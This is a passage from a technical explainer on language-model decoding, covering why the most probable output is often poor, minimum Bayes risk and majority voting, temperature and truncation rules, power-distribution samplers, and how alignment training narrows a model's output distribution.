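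Beam search can still miss the most probable response. Suppose three openings have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first two each lead to ten equally likely endings, so no complete response that starts with them has a probability above 0.04. The third has only one possible ending, so the complete response has a probability of 0.25 and is the most probable, but a beam of size 2 drops its opening at the first step.

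Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to measure how often this happens in machine translation. Their exact search works because adding a token never raises the probability of a text. It starts with the translation that beam search found, explores other continuations one by one, and abandons any partial translation whose probability is below that of the best complete one so far. When nothing is left to explore, the best translation found is the mode, the model's most probable translation.

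The search covered 2,169 English sentences, which a standard transformer model translated into German. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with a beam of 10 missed it for 57.7%. A beam of 100 took ten times as long and still missed it for 53.6%.

### Why no fast method works in general

Exact search is practical only when it can abandon most continuations early. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted it to translations of a certain length, some sentences took more than a day each, and they excluded those sentences.

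Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the most probable response is hard by constructing a model from a logical formula with m variables, each either true or false. The model first writes m random bits, which represent one setting of the variables. If that setting makes the formula true, the response ends there and has probability 1/2ᵐ. If not, the model writes one more random bit before ending, which halves the response's probability. With three variables, each response that satisfies the formula has probability 1/8, and every other response has probability 1/16.

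Anyone who could find the mode of such a model could therefore tell whether the formula has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem. No known algorithm solves all large cases of this problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the mode is at least as hard, which makes it NP-hard.

Memory makes the difference. If a model's next-token probabilities depend only on the last word or two, a search can group all partial responses that end in the same words and keep the best of each group, because they all have the same possible futures. A language model's probabilities can depend on the whole text so far, so no two partial responses are interchangeable. (Some older models are hard to search for another reason. *Parsing Inside-Out* shows that finding the most likely string is NP-complete for hidden Markov models, in which many hidden paths can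 produce the same string and their probabilities have to be added up.)

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, had already proved stronger results for recurrent networks, the language models that preceded transformers. In general, no algorithm can decide whether at least one string has a probability above a given threshold. If the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm exists, but the most probable string may be longer than any computable limit. With a reasonable limit on length, the problem is NP-complete, and even getting arbitrarily close to the highest probability is hard.

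All these proofs concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every model, but a given trained model may still be easy to search on a particular prompt, as Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment shows. The computation required therefore doesn't by itself explain why developers don't put more effort into approximating the mode.

### Empty translations

The results of exact search explain this better. Stahlberg and Byrne compared the resulting translations with human ones using BLEU, which scores overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 100.

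| Method | Missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sequence token, for more than half of the sentences they tested. This happened for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search gave good translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones, which Stahlberg and Byrne call a highly unsatisfactory conclusion.

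Forbidding very short translations didn't solve the problem, because many of the most probable translations that remained were only slightly longer than the minimum. But the most probable translation was a good one when the search was limited to translations of the same length as the human one. On the 48% of sentences where this was feasible, exact search scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the decoding rule rather than the model. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On the standard test sets, the distinct translations among those samples together covered an average of 7–9% of the model's probability for German, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. The samples included an empty translation for 3% to 33% of the test sentences, depending on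 the language pair, and for those sentences only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. The empty translation can therefore be the most probable single translation and still be very rare, because the model spreads the rest of its probability over an enormous number of other translations.

The samples also resembled human translations more closely in length and word choice than beam search output did. However, a single sample was usually a worse translation. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets and beam search averaged 28.6. A model can have a good distribution even if neither its mode nor a random sample is the translation a user would want.

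### Repetition

Translation leaves fairly little freedom, since the source sentence determines most of the content. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied open-ended writing. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

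| Source of the text | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, size 16 | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Holtzman and colleagues computed the perplexity with GPT-2 itself. A perplexity of 1.5 means that the tokens had a geometric mean probability of about two thirds, while 12.4 corresponds to about 8%. Greedy decoding and beam search thus produced text far more predictable than human writing. Plain sampling avoided the repetition, but its text was less predictable than human writing and often incoherent.

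Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase is repeated, the model gives a higher probability to repeating it again, so a decoder that always takes probable tokens gets stuck repeating it. Larger beams reduced the measured repetition mainly because the texts became shorter. In one example, the model stopped generating immediately when the beam size was 64 or more.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" conjectures that the most probable text is often poor because of how people use language. People try not to state the obvious, so they regularly use words that are hard to predict, and a text in which every word is the expected one sounds wrong. If that is right, better next-token prediction wouldn't make the most probable text good.

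### A hundred coin flips

A biased coin shows how the most probable sequence can be unlike typical ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. Heads is the more likely result of every flip, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is 11 million times smaller. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, so their combined probability is about 8%. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, while 100 heads is so improbable that nobody is likely to ever see it.

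In information theory, a sequence is typical if its log-probability is close to minus the total entropy of the process that generates it. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the entropy is 0.673 nats per flip, or 67.3 for a hundred flips. A sequence with 60 heads has a log-probability of −67.3, so it is typical. A sequence of 100 heads is more probable, at −51.1, but it is not typical. For long sequences, nearly all the probability belongs to typical ones, yet greedy decoding from a perfect model of the coin would return 100 heads every time. Eikema and Aziz connect the rarity of the most probable translations to the same idea.

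The mode can be a good answer even when it is unrepresentative, as it is in the coin example. If heads meant a correct step in a calculation and tails a mistake, 100 heads would be the only sequence worth having. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a model has perfectly learned a collection of 100-word stories with one word in ten misspelled. Its samples contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. Its mode has no misspellings, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word.

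They also describe the opposite case. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is one of ten fixed pieces of junk. Each piece of junk has a probability of 10⁻¹³, while each good abstract has a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰. The mode is therefore junk, even if the model is perfect, but a user who samples will see junk only once in a trillion responses. The drain example had a mild version of this problem when D was always worded the same way.

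This argument shows that a good model can have a bad mode, but it doesn't establish what caused the empty translations. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs (2020)* reports them from a system whose training data contained none, so contaminated data can't be the whole explanation. It identifies label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the probability of each correct token by about 0.05, as one cause. If every token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90, a correct translation of 40 tokens loses almost nine tenths of its probability, while the empty translation has only one token to predict. Long translations are at a disadvantage in both explanations.

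### Do instruction-tuned models have better modes?

Yoshida and colleagues found the exact mode, or most probable answer, for each of 1,000 instructions using LLaMA-7B, a base model, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Fine-tuning on complete answers therefore removed most of the empty modes.

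Fine-tuning didn't remove the other kinds of bad mode. Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. The fine-tuned models' empty modes came mostly from open-ended requests, while LLaMA's non-empty modes came mostly from factual questions with a single answer. This fits the argument about abstracts, since a question with many good answers leaves little probability for each.

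Better answers often had probabilities not far below those of the bad ones. In one case, a translation model gave the empty string a probability of 0.037% as the English version of a Chinese headline. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at 0.007%. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, the result was nearly always fluent and relevant, provided the length allowed a full sentence. The search required too much computation beyond 12 tokens.

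The LLaMA experiment used a beam search guided by a FUDGE-style classifier, which predicted whether the response would be good. Human raters preferred the guided search's responses in 55% of cases and those of ordinary beam search in 30.5%. The classifier had learned from a reward model's scores, so part of the improvement may come from selecting better answers rather than from avoiding degenerate ones.

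These models are small, date from 2023 and were trained without reinforcement learning, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability on fewer responses, which brings the mode closer to what users see when they sample. But the mode is then only as good as the reward, as D showed in the drain example. Some developers of recent reasoning models still advise against greedy decoding. A system can also sharpen the probabilities of whole responses and then sample from them, which favours probable responses without always returning the mode.

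### Choosing the most useful answer

The best decoding rule depends on what counts as success. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, assume that a model has learned the true distribution perfectly and compare decoding goals. If an output counts as correct only when it matches the true sequence in full, the best rule is to return the mode, which is the most probable output. Plain sampling falls short of this goal because it sometimes returns a less probable output. But it is optimal when the goal is to produce text with the same distribution as human text, where a rule that always returns one output fails completely.

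Users often want something else, namely a good answer in any wording. Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR) makes this the objective. It needs a utility u(y,h), a number that measures how good the candidate h would be if y were the right response. The rule then chooses

h* = argmax over h of E[u(y,h)], where y is a sample from π(y|x)

A system can choose the response that agrees best, on average, with the model's own responses, which it uses in place of the unknown right answer. If the utility, which measures agreement, is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, a response's expected utility is its probability, so the system chooses the most probable response. Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the most probable response therefore assumes this very strict utility.

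In the drain example, B and C both recommend a plunger. Suppose u is 1 for the same response, 0.8 between B and C, and 0 for any other pair. Under the reference model the expected utilities are:

| Response | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A (call a plumber) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B (use a plunger) | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.46 |
| C (detailed safe instructions) | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44 |
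| D (unsafe) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

MBR returns B, although A is the mode, because the two plunger answers are similar and so raise each other's expected utility. After reinforcement learning with β = 1, it returns C with an expected utility of 0.45, just ahead of D with 0.43. At β = 0.5, D has 75% of the probability, and MBR returns it by a wide margin. Choosing the response that agrees most with the others can avoid a rare or isolated mistake, but not one that the model makes most of the time.

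Computing the rule exactly is even harder than finding the most probable response. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk (2025)* calls it "doubly intractable" because both the search for h and the average over y cover all possible responses. In practice, systems draw several samples and compare each one with all the others, which takes up to 900 comparisons for 30 samples. An empty response usually scores badly because it resembles none of the others.

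Eikema and Aziz tested minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility. On the test sets, MBR averaged 26.0 for Nepali and Sinhala, against 24.3 for beam search, but 34.4 for German, against 37.1. They also graded the results with METEOR, which favours MBR because MBR optimises it. Choosing the sample closest to the human translation would have scored 28.9 for Nepali and Sinhala and 38.3 for German, so the samples contained better translations than the ones MBR selected.

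A rule that picks one of several samples cannot return an answer better than the best sample. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty (2026)* avoids this limit for answers with a mathematical structure, where the optimal answer can often be computed directly. For example, the best choice for a numerical estimate judged by squared error is the mean of the samples, even if no sample equals it.

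### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the best-known case of MBR for language models. The system samples several responses to a question, each with its own reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. To see the connection, let a(y) be the final answer of response y, and let u(y,h) be 1 if a(y) = a(h) and 0 otherwise. Then

E[u(y,h)] = Σ π(y|x), summed over all responses y with a(y) = a(h)

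The share of votes an answer receives estimates its total probability across all lines of reasoning. *It's MBR All the Way Down (2023)* sets out this relationship and uses it to explain why voting works better with sampled responses than with beam search output, which isn't a fair sample of the model's distribution.

Suppose a model can reach the right answer to a maths question, 12, through 50 different responses, each with a probability of 0.01. It can reach a wrong answer, 15, through five responses, each with a probability of 0.04, and the remaining 0.30 is spread thinly over other wrong answers. The most probable response ends in 15. But 12 has a total probability of 0.50 and 15 only 0.20, so with enough samples, a majority vote on the final answer picks 12. Choosing the most probable response fails here for the same reason as in translation, because the right answer's probability is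 divided among many ways of writing it.

In an early result cited by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)*, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems. According to *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, the strong results that the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 achieved by consensus can also be read as MBR with exact matching of answers. Welleck and colleagues describe a version that weights each vote by a reward model's score.

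The guide also claims that accuracy always rises with the number of samples, although the gains shrink after about 40 samples. That is true only for questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any other. The right answer can win with as little as 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. But if 30% of a model's responses give the right answer and 40% agree on the same wrong one, a single sample is right 30% of the time, while a vote over enough samples is almost always wrong.

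## What do temperature, top-k and top-p do to the distribution?

Searching for the most probable text often gives poor results, and plain sampling occasionally picks a token that makes no sense. Many decoding rules work between these extremes by changing the model's next-token probabilities at each step and then sampling from the changed distribution.

### Four rules on one distribution

For the next word after "So long and thanks for", the toy model from the first section assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

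Temperature sampling divides every logit by the temperature τ before the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and renormalising. At τ = 0.5 we square the four probabilities, which gives 0.194, 0.109, 0.023 and 0.006, and divide each by their sum, 0.331. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the more probable tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the distribution more even. As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

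Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the others to zero and rescales. With k = 2, only "all" and "the" remain.

Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For p = 0.9, the top two tokens total only 0.77, so top-p also keeps "your", which brings the total to 0.92.

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.044 and all four words stay.

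| Rule | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

After "all", the distribution is more concentrated, with probabilities of 0.77, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.02. Top-k again keeps two words. Top-p now keeps two instead of three, and min-p keeps two instead of four, because both rules depend on how the probability is spread.

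Two programs with the same settings can produce different text if they apply the rules in a different order. Applying top-p to the original distribution leaves three words. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 first raises the combined probability of "all" and "the" to 0.91, so top-p keeps only those two.

### Why cut the tail?

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and softmax gives each of them a nonzero probability. Suppose that at every step 40,000 tokens would make no sense, and the model gives each one a probability of one in ten million. Their combined probability is 0.4%, which hardly matters for a single token. But in a response of 500 tokens, plain sampling picks at least one of them 87% of the time. The model then has to continue from text unlike its training data, so one bad token can lead to others.

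Training does little to stop a model from giving nonsense a small probability, because moving 1% of the probability there raises the cross-entropy loss by only 0.01 per token. Cutting off the small probabilities can therefore bring the output closer to what the demonstrators would write.

Cutting also removes good text, since human writers often use words that are hard to predict. If a rule removes 5% of the probability at every step, only 0.6% of the 100-token responses that plain sampling would produce remain possible. The relative probabilities of the remaining responses also change because, as with masking, the probability of a removed token passes to the other tokens at that step, whatever endings they lead to.

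A high temperature makes the tail much heavier. If one token has probability 0.5 and 5,000 others have 0.0001 each, a temperature of 2 lowers the leading token's probability to 0.014. Top-p with p = 0.9 then keeps about 4,500 of the rare tokens, while min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes them all.

Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p for this situation in *Turning Up the Heat*, and reported that it gave better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) disputed this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They found that the original analysis of human ratings omitted data and misapplied statistical tests, and that min-p showed no advantage once they corrected these errors. They also found that min-p did no better than the other rules on standard benchmarks when each was tuned equally. The arithmetic above explains why min-p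 tolerates high temperatures, but someone who wants coherent text can also lower the temperature.

### A small optimisation problem at every token

Ji and colleagues treat all these rules as solutions of one problem. At each step, the decoder chooses the distribution q over next tokens that maximises

Σ q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q), with q(v) = 0 for every token outside an allowed set

Here s(v) is the logit of token v, and the first term is the average score. The regulariser Ω penalises unwanted shapes of the distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the solution is greedy decoding, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring token.

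For sampling, Ω is the negative entropy, Σ q log q, which penalises concentrated distributions. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another must not change the total, so

s(v) − λ (log q(v) + 1)

has to be the same for every token. Solving for q gives q(v) ∝ exp(s(v)/λ), which is the softmax with temperature λ.

For the toy model at λ = 1, the softmax distribution has an average score of 0.80 and an entropy of 1.21, for a total of 2.01. Always choosing "all" would give 1.20, and giving each word a probability of one quarter would give 1.81. (The KL-regularised objective of reinforcement learning has the same form, with whole responses in place of tokens and a reference model in place of the uniform distribution that entropy favours.)

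*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) explains that top-k and top-p solve the same entropy problem on a smaller set of tokens. Min-p differs only in how it chooses the set. The optimisation determines the probabilities within the allowed set but takes the set as given, so it does not justify a top-p cutoff of 90% over 95%, or any cutoff at all.

Other regularisers can remove tokens on their own. Sparsemax, for example, uses half the sum of squared probabilities as the penalty. With λ = 1, the toy model's solution is 0.65 for "all", 0.35 for "the" and exactly zero for the other two words.

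The framework can also be used to design new rules, such as the Best-of-K decoder of Ji and colleagues, which is for systems that draw K responses and then choose among them. It adds a term for the chance that a promising token appears at least once in K draws, 1 − (1 − q(v))ᴷ, and a KL penalty for moving away from the model's distribution. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.0% to 71.6% at temperature 0.9, while running time rose only from 15.8 to 16.9 seconds.

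### The best token and the best response

A decoder that solves such a problem at every token can still miss the best response, as in the earlier "Yes" and "No" example. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4. Ten endings can follow "a", each with probability 0.1. Two can follow "b", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding picks "a" and produces a response with probability 0.06. The most probable response starts with "b" and has probability 0.36.

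Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At temperature 0.5, b has a probability of 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.308, less than under plain sampling.

The power distribution sharpens whole responses instead. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and renormalises once:

π_α(y|x) = π(y|x)^α / Σ π(y′|x)^α, summed over all responses y′

With α = 2, each of the ten responses that start with a gets a weight of 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.036 in total. The two that start with b get a total of 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.1312, so the probability of b is 0.1312/0.1672 = 0.785.

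| Method | First token is b | Most probable response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.304 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

To draw from the power distribution one token at a time, a decoder would have to give each token v the weight

π(v|x, text so far)^α × ζ(v)

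where ζ(v) is the sum of π(ending)^α over all endings that can follow v. In the example, ζ is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 after a and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after b. Temperature sampling uses the first factor and leaves out the second. Masking made the same kind of simplification when it ignored the chance of a safe ending. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the temperature and power distributions can lie almost as far apart as two distributions can, even for responses of two tokens.

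### Sampling from the power distribution

Nobody can compute ζ for a real model, because it sums over every possible ending. Karan and Du (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their sampler generates a draft, picks a random position in it, regenerates everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version.

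The decision depends only on the ratio of the two versions' weights, so the unknown sum over all responses cancels. In the example with a and b, suppose the sampler always restarts from the first token and draws new versions by plain sampling. With α = 2, it accepts a new version with probability π(new)/π(old), or 1 if the new version is more probable. It always accepts a move from a response of probability 0.06 to the one of 0.36, and accepts the reverse move one time in six. After enough steps, it returns each response with the probability given by the power distribution.

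Karan and Du build up the response in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten revisions after each block. They use α = 4 and generate the revisions at temperature 0.25 for reasoning tasks. They wanted to test the common suspicion that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks mainly concentrates probability on solutions that were already likely under the base model. If so, a better sampler should achieve much the same without training. They compared their sampler with versions of the same models trained by GRPO on maths problems.

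| Test and model | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

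Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. But a low temperature alone accounts for more than half of the improvement over plain sampling in all six rows. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature gains 19.4 of the 25.2 points, and its score of 69.0% is close to the Best-of-K decoder's 71.6%. The largest advantage over GRPO, almost 60 points for Phi on HumanEval, is weak evidence about sampling because training had made that model worse.

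On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, power sampling scored 38.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 35.3% at low temperature and 39.9% after GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general helpfulness with a language model as judge, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models, though by at most one point. Low-temperature sampling beat both for Phi.

The power sampler's outputs also remained varied. Karan and Du counted a MATH500 problem as solved if any of several samples was right. With more samples, the GRPO model's score soon stopped rising, while the power sampler's kept rising until it matched that of plain sampling.

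For a typical MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, the sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. This multiple grows in proportion to the answer's length, so it would be nearly 18 for an answer twice as long.

### Faster samplers

The revisions are slow because they have to happen one after another. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) measured their running time at 10 to 43 times that of ordinary decoding. The paper's own method generates 64 responses in parallel at temperature 1/α and gives each a weight, which it updates after every token. Occasionally, it copies responses with high weights and drops those with low ones. At the end, it picks one response with probability proportional to its weight.

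In the example, the weights correct for the difference between temperature sampling and the power distribution. Each step multiplies a response's weight by Σ π(v)^α over the possible next tokens. With α = 2, this factor is 0.1 after a and 0.82 after b. Sampling at temperature 0.5 chooses b with probability 0.308. After weighting, b's share is 0.308 × 0.82 divided by the total weight, which is 0.785, the same as its share under the power distribution. Azizi and colleagues prove that 1/α is the best temperature for this purpose, because the factor then doesn't depend on which token the system draws.

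With Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 71.5% on MATH500 and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, while the Metropolis–Hastings sampler scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long. Power-SMC still has to compute 64 responses, but a graphics processor can work on them all at once.

Zhou and colleagues kept the Metropolis–Hastings sampler but changed where it restarts. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so the new version repeats the same approach with small changes. Their sampler restarts more often at positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, which often marks a choice between approaches. In a test on MATH500, 63% of final answers differed from each other after restarts at large jumps, compared with 47% at small ones. The change raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 67.4% to 71.9%.

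In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out an error in how earlier implementations handle length. A revision could shorten a response but never lengthen it again. In their smallest example, the model chooses at each step between a word and the end token with equal probability, and a response has at most two tokens. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the immediate ending a probability of 2/3 and each two-token text 1/6, but the faulty sampler eventually returns only the immediate ending. Their correction lets every revision use the full available length. They also run samplers with different values of α in parallel and exchange drafts between them, so that an approach found at a low α can pass to a sampler with a higher α.

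### Do the samplers reach their target?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that these methods don't sample from the power distribution with any realistic amount of computation. When they ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps, almost every revision it accepted was more probable than the current draft, and at high α it soon stopped changing the draft. In Power-SMC, a few responses quickly acquired nearly all the weight. Within 64 tokens, the 64 weighted responses were equivalent to only about eight equally weighted ones, and by the end they all descended from six openings. Changing α hardly affected the probabilities of the output texts.

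On this account, the samplers work because they search for probable text. To test it, Talwar and colleagues wrote a simple search that runs 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. They also fine-tuned models directly towards the power distribution. This is possible because the power distribution is the solution of the KL-regularised objective when the reward is β(α − 1) log πref(y|x), so ordinary reinforcement learning can aim at it with the model's own log-probability as the reward. Their accuracies on MATH500 were:

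| Method, α = 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Simple search | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning towards the power distribution | Failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The simple search nearly matched Power-SMC in mathematics, although it does not sample from the power distribution. On GPQA it did worse than Power-SMC, and choosing the complete response with the highest average log-probability per token did slightly better than both. Fine-tuning gave the best result with the instruction-tuned Qwen model but did worse than Power-SMC with Phi. With the base Qwen model, it produced answers that were far too short.

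This failure resembles the empty translations that exact search produces, since raising the probabilities to the fourth power multiplies the advantage of short responses. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers give answers of reasonable length because they fail to match their target distribution.

Other results partly contradict the critique. Zhou and colleagues let best-of-n use at least as many tokens as their sampler and choose responses by average log-probability, but their sampler still scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. So selecting among finished responses doesn't reproduce the whole gain. But a sampler that revises its drafts can also be a better search method, so this result doesn't show that it reaches the power distribution. Power-SMC and Metropolis–Hastings give nearly identical results over repeated samples, which Azizi and colleagues take as confirmation that both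 have the same target. But two similar search methods could also produce such results. In the fine-tuning experiment, the training loss shows that a model is getting closer to the power distribution but not how close it is, because the loss contains the unknown sum over all responses.

### When sharpening helps

Even a perfect sampler would improve accuracy only if the model gives correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, make this exact for tasks where a response is either right or wrong. If P is the chance of a correct response under the power distribution, then

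dP/dα = P(1 − P) × (average log-probability of correct responses − average log-probability of incorrect ones)

with both averages taken under the current power distribution. Raising α helps while the difference is positive and hurts once it is negative. For very large α, only the most probable correct response and the most probable incorrect one matter.

Sharpening lowers accuracy on the maths question used to explain majority voting, because each response that led to the main wrong answer was four times as probable as each correct one. Plain sampling is right half of the time. If the other wrong responses are each rare enough to ignore, sampling from the power distribution is right 38% of the time with α = 2 and 4% with α = 4.

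In the drain example, squaring the reference model's probabilities and renormalising them lowers the probability of the dangerous answer, D, from 10% to 3.3%, but it also lowers that of the best safe answer, C, from 20% to 13.3%. Once reinforcement learning with the faulty reward has made D the most likely answer, the same operation makes D even more likely.

The best α also differs between questions of the same kind. Xiao and colleagues tried five values from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. Accuracy was highest at α = 16 on one problem, while another was always solved at α = 2. Using α = 4 for every problem, as Karan and Du did, gave an average accuracy 17 percentage points lower than using the best tested value for each. Since nobody knows the right answers in advance, their method adjusts α according to whether the responses that agree with each other are also the more probable ones. It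 can therefore change α in the wrong direction when most responses agree on the same mistake.

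## Does alignment training make sampling nearly deterministic?

If training gave one response nearly all the probability, sampling and maximising would almost always return the same text, so the decoding rule would hardly matter. Alignment training moves models in this direction, but how far depends on whether we look at single tokens, whole responses or the ideas in them.

### Counting plausible next tokens

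Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. For responses of N tokens,

branching factor = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and a deterministic one would have 1. The toy model's choice after "So long and thanks for" is equivalent to 3.4 equally likely words, and its choice after "all" to 2.0.

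Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks ranging from exam questions to stories, with 50 responses per prompt. Alignment typically divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of a response the drop was sometimes much larger, from 12 to 1.2. Alignment had a much larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

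Even a branching factor of 1.2 allows many different responses, because the choices multiply with each token. If it stayed at 1.2 for 100 tokens, the responses would be as varied as 83 million equally likely ones, although many of these might differ only in wording. The measurements also exclude unlikely tokens, because they used a top-p of 0.9. When one token has a probability of 0.95, for example, top-p keeps only that token and the step counts as having no choice.

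The branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, even in base models and even when the prompt consists of random characters, so alignment isn't the only cause of narrowing. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Models therefore become more predictable partly because they condition on their own earlier text.

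### Decoding settings after alignment

With fewer plausible tokens to choose from, temperature and top-p should make less difference. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and let the models reason before answering.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Plain sampling | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
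| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
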